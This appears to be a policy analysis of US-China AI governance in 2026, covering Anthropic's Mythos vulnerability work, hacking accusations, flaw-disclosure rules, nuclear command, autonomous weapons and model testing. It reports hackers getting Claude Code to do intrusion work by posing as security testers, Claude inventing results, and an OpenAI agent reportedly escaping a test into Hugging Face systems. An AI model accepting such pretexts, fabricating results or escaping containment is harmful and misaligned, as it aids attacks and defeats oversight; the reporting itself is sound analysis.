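The problem became urgent on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system.

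Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, beginning with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and about 45 other organisations. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that people could no longer check and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, and predicted that many rivals would have similar models within six to 12 months.

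MacCarthy and Schonander report that no Chinese institution took part and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The refusal is consistent with the project's launch announcement, in which Anthropic named China among the states whose hackers threaten infrastructure and argued that the new capabilities gave the US and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead in AI.

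The exclusion is only partial. Mythos found flaws in the Linux kernel, for instance, and Chinese users of Linux can install the same fixes as everyone else. But a Chinese bank can't use Mythos to check its own software, and Glasswing partners have little reason to check it for the bank.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both Fable and the more capable Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as abroad. Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone in response. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The department lifted the controls on Fable on June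 30, but in mid-July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US users.

US officials gave different reasons for the restrictions. In Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said they were meant to keep infrastructure safe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A Chinese official could accept the first reason, but the second would probably confirm his suspicions.

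### Chinese reactions

In August, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that officials in Beijing were concerned about the cyber capabilities of American frontier models. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this private fear of one closed model with China's public support for open AI. Both are foreign accounts of what officials were thinking, so they deserve some caution.

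China's Foreign Ministry made a related complaint in March, when few people knew about Mythos. A Chinese broadcaster had asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to help it search China's power grids and utilities for flaws it could exploit in a war. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US had been attacking China's critical infrastructure, and "pre-positioning" in it, since before the development of AI. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access in peacetime for use in a conflict. The US has accused China of the same thing since 2023, over a group it calls Volt Typhoon. Anyone who believes Mao's account probably sees Mythos as a weapon that one side has kept for itself.

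Xiao criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for requesting substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use American models for defence, but they would keep that subject out of the talks because it is too politically toxic in Washington.

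### Accusations in both directions

In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code, its coding tool, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Glasswing partners use Mythos for much the same work, so attackers and defenders are hard to distinguish by the task alone.

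*Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (The Star, 2025) notes that Anthropic expressed high confidence about who was responsible but didn't disclose how it had identified them. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Lin said he did not know the specifics, dismissed accusations made without evidence and said that China opposes hacking. The ministry had responded similarly that September, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), after agencies from several countries accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of targeting critical infrastructure. A stock denial is weak evidence either way. Anthropic could watch the attackers use its model, so its account of what they did is credible, but outsiders have to trust its claim about who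 they were.

The main Chinese accusation against an AI company came in July 2026. China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry manages, warned that versions of Claude Code from April to late June contained a "backdoor" that could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already confirmed hiding code in the tool to track users' locations and so stop people from illicitly copying its models. Anthropic responded to the warning by saying that users in China were never authorised to have the tool.

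This is the best documented of the accusations, because the accused company confirmed the main fact. "Backdoor" is still a loaded word, since it usually means a hidden way into a system, while this code sent information out. ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that Alibaba told its staff about its internal ban on Claude a week before the warning, so the company wasn't simply following the regulator. Xiao, however, writes that the database's finding prompted the ban.

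Bessent made the most recent accusation on November 12, 2026, when he said of an attack on refrigerators in French grocery stores, "That was a Chinese model." The attackers had switched on defrosting at hundreds of supermarkets on the night of October 11 and set the temperature to 50°C. Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) reports that France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that investigators found Farsi text and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. None of the evidence it describes concerns an AI model. Iran denied responsibility, and International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that nobody had independently substantiated Bessent's claim.

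China answered through the state-run Global Times. In Yin (2026), *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, the Chinese professor Hu Qimu objected that Bessent had offered no technical evidence and was creating a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI. The objection about evidence is fair. DeepSeek's poor refusal record in CAISI's tests makes it plausible that a hacker would prefer a Chinese model, but it is not evidence about this particular attack.

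Even if Bessent was right, an Iranian unit's use of a model that anyone can download wouldn't make China responsible, just as the use of Claude for spying in the 2025 campaign didn't make the US responsible. Bessent complained only that Chinese models lack guardrails. A week later, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argued that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead, an approach that depends on China being behind and gives it no other role.

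### Rules on reporting software flaws

A software flaw is useful to an attacker until the maker fixes it and users install the fix. The obvious way for the two countries to cooperate would be to warn each other about flaws that threaten both, but their rules make this difficult.

| | Legal duty to report | What happens to unfixed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| China | Makers of network products must tell the industry ministry within two days of learning of a flaw | Researchers may not normally publish them, or give them to foreigners other than the product's maker |
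| US | No general duty on private companies | By custom, the finder tells the maker first and often waits about 90 days before publishing; agencies may keep flaws they find secret |
| EU | Since September 2026, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours if attackers are already exploiting a flaw | The warning goes to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| UK | No general duty on private companies | Similar custom; intelligence agencies may also keep flaws secret |

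The Chinese rules took effect in September 2021. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast amount of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as a Western researcher would have done. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

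Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) traced how vulnerability reports sent to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) can reach bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. If a Glasswing partner found a flaw in a power station controller and warned a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment uses the same code, the manufacturer would have to report the flaw to MIIT within two days, possibly weeks before a fix was ready. An American security official would see this as handing a weapon to Chinese intelligence.

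Chinese officials have a comparable reason for distrust. The US government has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying or attack. In 2017 criminals and spies got access to a Windows exploit that the NSA had kept secret. The US and Britain say North Korean hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and hit Chinese universities and petrol stations.

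Anthropic's practice offers a limited way around the problem. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Two governments could exchange such hashes to show good faith and build some confidence, but the hashes wouldn't help anyone fix the flaws in systems such as power stations.

### What both sides still want to protect

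Chinese security officials reacted to the French attack much as Western ones might. Two weeks before Bessent spoke, the Ministry of State Security published an article about the attack warning that hackers can now damage physical equipment as well as steal data. It advised readers to use strong passwords and switch off unnecessary remote access. The Chinese news site Guancha said that the attack had affected France's public blood bank, and that supermarkets in five other European countries had reported attacks on their cooling systems.

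The two governments also share a set of 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. A group of UN experts that included Chinese and American members agreed on them in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, where doing so would breach international law. Under others, they should not knowingly let attackers use their territory, and should encourage responsible reporting of security flaws. In 2021 a later UN expert group gave healthcare, energy, water and finance as examples of critical infrastructure.

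But the norm on infrastructure covers only damage and disruption, while the most serious accusations between Beijing and Washington concern pre-positioning, in which an intruder gains access and breaks nothing. Each government can therefore endorse the norm and still prepare to attack the other's grid. China and the West also disagree about whether new international rules are needed. Guancha quotes China's Foreign Ministry calling for them, whereas Western governments have mostly wanted states to follow existing law and norms.

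Ransomware gangs rob companies in both China and the US, so cooperating against non-state attackers seems easier, but criminal and state hacking can be hard to tell apart. Files leaked in 2024 from I-Soon, a private Chinese contractor, showed that it hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Legal cooperation is also uneven. China, the EU and the UK signed a UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, but the US did not sign at the ceremony.

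### Protected categories and negative lists

Xiao proposes that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Both ideas appear under the heading of misuse by non-state actors, but ransomware gangs won't follow lists written by two governments. The lists would mainly restrain the governments themselves, so the proposal is more ambitious than its heading suggests.

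Hospitals are the best candidate for a protected category because disabling one brings little military advantage and no government would want to defend doing it. Finance is harder to protect. Corrupted bank records could hurt both economies, but intelligence services will want to keep reading those records, so a promise would have to ban tampering and still allow spying. Power grids are the hardest because military planners on both sides probably regard them as targets. A promise not to break into them would also be almost impossible to check, since a hidden intrusion looks the same whether its purpose is spying or preparing an attack.

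Such a list has a precedent, though with only one item. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions of this kind fall, although the decline had started before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise was specific enough for people to argue about whether China had kept it. The phrase "unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities" is too vague for that, so any list would need to name particular acts. One possible entry is releasing an agent that spreads by itself and that its operator can't stop, which would also endanger the country that released it.

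American experts disagree about whether even this is realistic. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the talks could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, while MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too ambitious until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about pre-positioning. A joint statement about hospitals would require so little of either side that it need not wait, though it would also have little effect.

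Xiao's suggestion about accidents may be more useful. An AI agent that strays into a foreign network by mistake could look like an attack, and the affected government may have little time to work out whether it was an accident. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open model from China's Z.ai helped contain it. If the agent had reached a Chinese company instead, a prompt admission from Washington, perhaps through the new incident channel, would have been more useful than any list.

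Xiao also wants the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. China's ban on disclosing unfixed flaws to foreigners applies to companies and researchers, so the ministry could presumably pass on a warning itself. But the engineers who understood the flaw best might not be allowed to answer the Americans' questions.

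## Human control of nuclear weapons and rules for autonomous weapons

At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is probably the most specific commitment on AI that leaders of the two countries have made together, because it covers a single decision.

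In a 2022 paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US, UK and France had promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than the Biden–Xi sentence, which covers only the decision itself, because "informing" also covers the radar warning or intelligence report that leads a president to consider firing. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the promise but credits it only to France and the UK.

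Congress has since put part of this agreement into US law. The defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. China does not seem to have published a comparable rule.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In November 2026 the leaders seemed to extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons. The day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's report of the same interview has a different version, that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the wording about major operations probably would not.

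In the Chinese account, from Xinhua, Xi spoke only of keeping AI in general under human control, and military use is not mentioned. Official accounts are selective, so the omission doesn't show that Xi disagreed with Bessent's version. But Beijing published the nuclear sentence itself in 2024, so the omission this time is a reason for caution. The main evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore one American official's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

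Almost every important word in Bessent's sentence needs a definition. Suppose a general approves an attack on an airfield, and 500 drones then choose their own targets there. A human was involved when the operation began, so both countries could say they had kept the agreement. If human involvement at the start is enough, the understanding would allow most of the autonomous weapons that diplomats in Geneva have debated for years. It is also unclear whether "launched" covers defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, or whether a small raid that starts a war counts as "major".

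### What comes before the decision to fire

Keeping a person in charge of the final order to use nuclear weapons is the easier part of maintaining human control. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, explains that nuclear command, control and communications includes systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and carrying out commands. AI could be used in any of these systems without giving the final order, and still influence what the person decides.

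Warning systems show how this could happen. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. A modern AI system might combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and report a 97% probability of attack to an officer in his position. If the system had been right in every exercise for ten years, the officer would find it much harder to trust his own doubts. He would still make the decision, but with little independent basis for it.

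According to RSIS, such a system could be wrong because there is very little data to train it on, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, for example to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. RSIS also warns that fast outputs leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy, and that officers under pressure may treat a machine's recommendation as more objective than a colleague's.

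Targeting has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify suspected fighters. If the report is right, an officer approved each strike but can't have used much judgement in 20 seconds. AI's influence is harder to see in planning. A system that ranks five ways to retaliate but omits the option of waiting for better information has already narrowed the decision.

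Robin Geiss heads UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he warns that the margin for human judgement is narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain". He adds that AI is spreading into so many areas, such as early warning and reconnaissance, that it is hard to identify the point where people lose control. The 2022 promise at least addresses these systems, but it requires only "involvement", and an officer who reads the machine's summary could claim to have been involved.

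Time pressure makes the problem worse. A country that intends to retaliate only after missiles have landed has time to check its warnings, while one that may fire before they land has only minutes. The US has long kept the option of firing on warning. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards a similar posture, although China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. If the Pentagon is right, both countries will have stronger reasons to use AI in early warning, a use the 2024 statement does not limit.

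### How the nuclear powers voted

Mexico and five other countries drafted the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies under which AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. When Mexico introduced the draft, it assured other countries that the text created no new process or mechanism and would cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

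| | Joint statement on human control | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2024, with the US | Abstained | Similar to that of the other nuclear states, according to RSIS |
| US | 2022 and 2024 | Against | The text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| UK | 2022 | Against | Same as the US |
| France | 2022 | Against | Same as the US |
| Russia | None comparable | Against | The nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first |

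The result looks odd because the resolution quotes commitments that four of these five governments had already made. The likely explanation is that the resolution demands human control over the command systems as a whole, not just the nuclear decision itself. Those systems include warning and communications, where the nuclear powers want to use AI. The resolution mentions benefits from AI only for disarmament and for verifying it. The Western objection therefore has some basis in the text, though it fits poorly with a promise to keep people involved in everything critical to "informing" a nuclear decision.

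RSIS found China's reasoning for abstaining close to that of the other nuclear states, so the abstention doesn't show that China is more willing than the West to accept limits. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

The US has moved further from the majority on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a UN committee voted 166 to 5 for a resolution that mostly asked countries to keep discussing the subject and invited them to a three-day meeting in 2026. China did not vote against the resolution, but the US did, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The US had supported a similar text in 2024, but now objected that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical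 technology".

### China's five features and one drone

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines these weapons so narrowly that its position may be no stricter than the American one. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five basic features of the unacceptable ones. On the most natural reading, a weapon counts as unacceptable only if it has all five.

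Suppose a soldier launches a small attack drone and sets it to search for tanks in an area five kilometres square. It circles for up to 40 minutes and attacks the first tank it recognises, without anyone approving the strike. The soldier can call it off until its final dive, and its software does not change during the flight.

| Feature | Meaning | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive power, or other means, to kill | Yes |
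| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable: nobody approves the attack, but the soldier chose the area and can stop it |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No |

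China's ban would not cover the drone, which certainly has one of the five features and perhaps a second. Jamming the soldier's radio would add a third, because nobody could then call the drone off. It would have the last two only if its designers let it attack anything it met and change its own behaviour in ways they couldn't predict. Few commanders would want such a weapon near their own troops. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so China's ban would forbid very little that is legal now.

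The 2022 paper treats autonomous weapons as acceptable if they obey the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time. The jammed drone is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the paper's definitions, because nobody can suspend it but it lacks two of the features of an unacceptable weapon. Armies constantly jam each other's radios, so this gap would matter in practice.

The Chinese paper also leaves room for later changes, because it describes its list as including "but not limited to" the five features. In 2018 the American analyst Elsa Kania called China's approach strategic ambiguity, in which China could appear to favour a ban while its armed forces kept developing the weapons most likely to be useful. Her description seems fair, although states also often open arms negotiations with a narrow definition.

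### American and European rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses a much broader definition but doesn't ban any type of weapon. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The example drone meets this definition. Senior officials would have to review it before development and again before the armed forces could use it, to check whether commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The drone would also have to stay within the time and area its operators intended, and break off or request instructions if it couldn't.

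This is a real internal check, and China has published nothing as detailed about its own procedures. But the directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Officials can also treat very little human involvement as "appropriate" if they decide that a situation requires speed.

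The US tried to spread similar practices through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023. The declaration calls for legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, including the UK, France and Germany, but not China or Russia. The first version contained the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons, but the US dropped that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023.

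European governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons require new law. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want a binding treaty. France and Germany have supported a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Their proposed ban would cover more weapons than China's, because a weapon wouldn't have to learn or attack indiscriminately to be banned. It probably wouldn't cover the example drone, since a soldier launches it and sets its limits.

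The UK has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Its 2022 defence policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the Pentagon's. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules than any major military power does. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit where, for how long and against what targets armies may use the others. Under its proposal, the example drone could be legal, but the same drone with software that looked for soldiers could not. Neither the Chinese list nor the American directive distinguishes between weapons that target people and those that don't.

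### Who signed the declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. Governments there signed non-binding texts, and the signatures show the US and China moving away from the process at different times:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | China | US | UK and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
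| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | Yes |

Russia signed none of them. The 2023 text was a call to action that required very little. The Seoul text was more specific and repeated the Western promise of human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China declined to endorse it, but two months later accepted the narrower sentence with Biden. This may be because China is willing to promise that a person will control the decision but not to discuss its warning systems, though it may also have had other objections to the Seoul text.

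The American refusal in 2026 came after the change of president and matches the votes at the UN. By then European governments were supporting principles that the US had helped to write but no longer endorsed, so it makes little sense to speak of one Western position on this subject.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members, including China, the US, Russia, the UK and France, decide by consensus, so any member can block a text.

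Pressure for a treaty had grown outside the convention. At the UN in November 2025, 156 countries voted for and five against a resolution that looked forward to negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A year later, 163 countries voted for another such resolution, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In September 2026, CCW members had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards treaty talks, though campaigners accused the US, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

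Before the decisive conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028. The US wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

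The conference ended on November 21, after an all-night session, with members agreeing to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The mandate therefore starts work on rules that may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically.

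Russia raised the main objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that talks on a binding mandate collapsed over Russian resistance, although an overwhelming majority wanted one. Activists also blamed the US. Both countries want freedom to develop autonomous weapons, and under the consensus rule the US could benefit from a Russian objection without pressing its own.

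China's position is less clear. It has long supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", but hasn't said what those conditions are. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the subject, named the US, Russia, India and Israel, but not China, as key opponents of negotiations. Beijing can therefore be more supportive of a treaty than Washington while giving up little, as long as the treaty uses China's definition.

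Thöni expects agreement within the next two years on which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which are legal but need rules. China, France and Germany all accept that division in principle, so it could be a basis for a text. The dispute will be about where to draw the line. If negotiators adopted China's five features, hardly any weapon would be forbidden, and whether the instrument had any effect would depend on the rules for the rest.

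### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they can't tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. A software update could let a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval attack by itself. Letting inspectors read the drone's code would reveal military secrets, and its owner could change the code after they left. Wreckage from an attack may not show whether a person approved the target.

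Nuclear command systems are even more closed. RSIS notes that they are isolated and opaque by design, and a government that explained how its warning system used AI might show an enemy how to deceive it. The UN resolution allows for this difficulty by asking nuclear states only to publish their policies and to inform others voluntarily "without prejudice to national security".

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record what its operator saw and ordered during an attack, and its owner would deposit a cryptographic hash of the record with an international body, so that the owner couldn't later alter the record unnoticed. But the hash wouldn't show that the operator had thought about the target, and it would only help if the owner agreed to disclose the record.

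### Whether unverified statements matter

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the 2024 nuclear statement did not need verification because each country had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, whatever the other did. In their account, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not whether to follow the policy. They see this as a possible model for other understandings on AI.

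The argument is convincing for the final decision to fire. Leaders gain little from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so they have little reason to cheat. A public statement can also strengthen officials who want to keep the policy, and give the other side something specific to ask about in a crisis. RSIS adds that four nuclear powers voted against a non-binding resolution, which suggests they expect even such texts to create some pressure.

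Critics can reply that a promise to do what one would have done anyway changes nothing. It may do harm if it persuades people that the problem is solved while AI spreads through nuclear warning and planning. A government that feared an attack could kill its leaders might also be tempted to remove humans from the launch chain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate after such an attack, though it reportedly kept a few officers in the chain.

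The protocol on blinding lasers that CCW members adopted in 1995 is somewhat encouraging, because China and the US both joined and no army is known to have made a practice of using the lasers, even though the protocol has no inspectors. But armies could manage without these lasers. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up, because an enemy can disable a drone that relies on a radio link to its operator by jamming the link, while a drone that can finish the attack alone would keep working. An army that kept an unverified promise to require human approval could lose battles to one that broke it.

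## Sovereignty, export controls and open-weight models

Two governments can accept an unverified promise if neither gains much by cheating. Few frontier AI risks meet that condition, so each side will eventually want to examine the other's models, laboratories or data centres. China objects to such scrutiny on sovereignty grounds, and the US increasingly makes a similar argument against foreign and global rules.

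### Competing claims of sovereignty

China holds that each state has the right to regulate AI within its own borders, and that other states should neither judge its political system nor deny it technology because of that system. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative takes both positions, calling for AI suppliers to obey local law abroad and opposing ideological blocs and technology barriers. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made the same objection to restrictions on DeepSeek, according to MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek*.

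In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", Xinhua reported. He also opposed placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Chinese ministries use almost the same words about American export controls.

China's emphasis on sovereignty doesn't fit very well with its objections to export controls. If a state may set its own rules, it can presumably also decide what to sell, and China itself restricts exports of rare earths and some algorithms.

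The Council of Europe's AI convention starts from the opposite principle. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the Biden administration signed it. Members must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report to each other on how they do so. China took no part in the negotiations, and a Chinese official could easily read the reporting duty as permission for foreigners to judge China's political system. The convention is fairly weak for frontier developers, though, because governments need not apply it to national security and have some choice over how to apply it to private companies.

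President Trump's officials invoke sovereignty differently, to protect American companies. At the UN in September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any central control of AI by international bodies. A month earlier, Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology firms. The EU's AI Act is an example of such rules, because it covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. European lawmakers see this as governing their own market.

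These claims make inspection and information sharing difficult. Inspectors in a foreign data centre would see its chips and perhaps learn who its customers are, and neither the United States nor China allows the other's inspectors in. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export, which makes it harder to share details of a model. A precise description of a model's safeguards would also help anyone trying to get around them.

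That leaves testing from outside, which is easier for the United States than for China. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. Chinese officials can't do this with the strongest American models, which are closed, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Open release has therefore exposed Chinese models to the foreign judgement that China's diplomats reject.

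### American tests of Chinese models

Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is supposed to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Officials reportedly ordered a pause in June 2026, but CAISI was still publishing reports on Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended quickly or did not cover them.

| Chinese model | Published | Tests | Main result |
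|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four US models | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight benchmarks, plus censorship in four languages | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About eight months behind the US frontier |
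| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capabilities and safeguards | Similar overall to a US model from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Two cyber tests, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Well below the best US models, above GLM-5.2 |

The first report, in which DeepSeek's models did badly on hijacking and harmful requests, came with a political message. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a US lawmaker hoped the results would help pass a ban.

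The later work is more careful than Lutnick's summary of the first. To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 lagged, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p*ᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI then converted ability into a score on which every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

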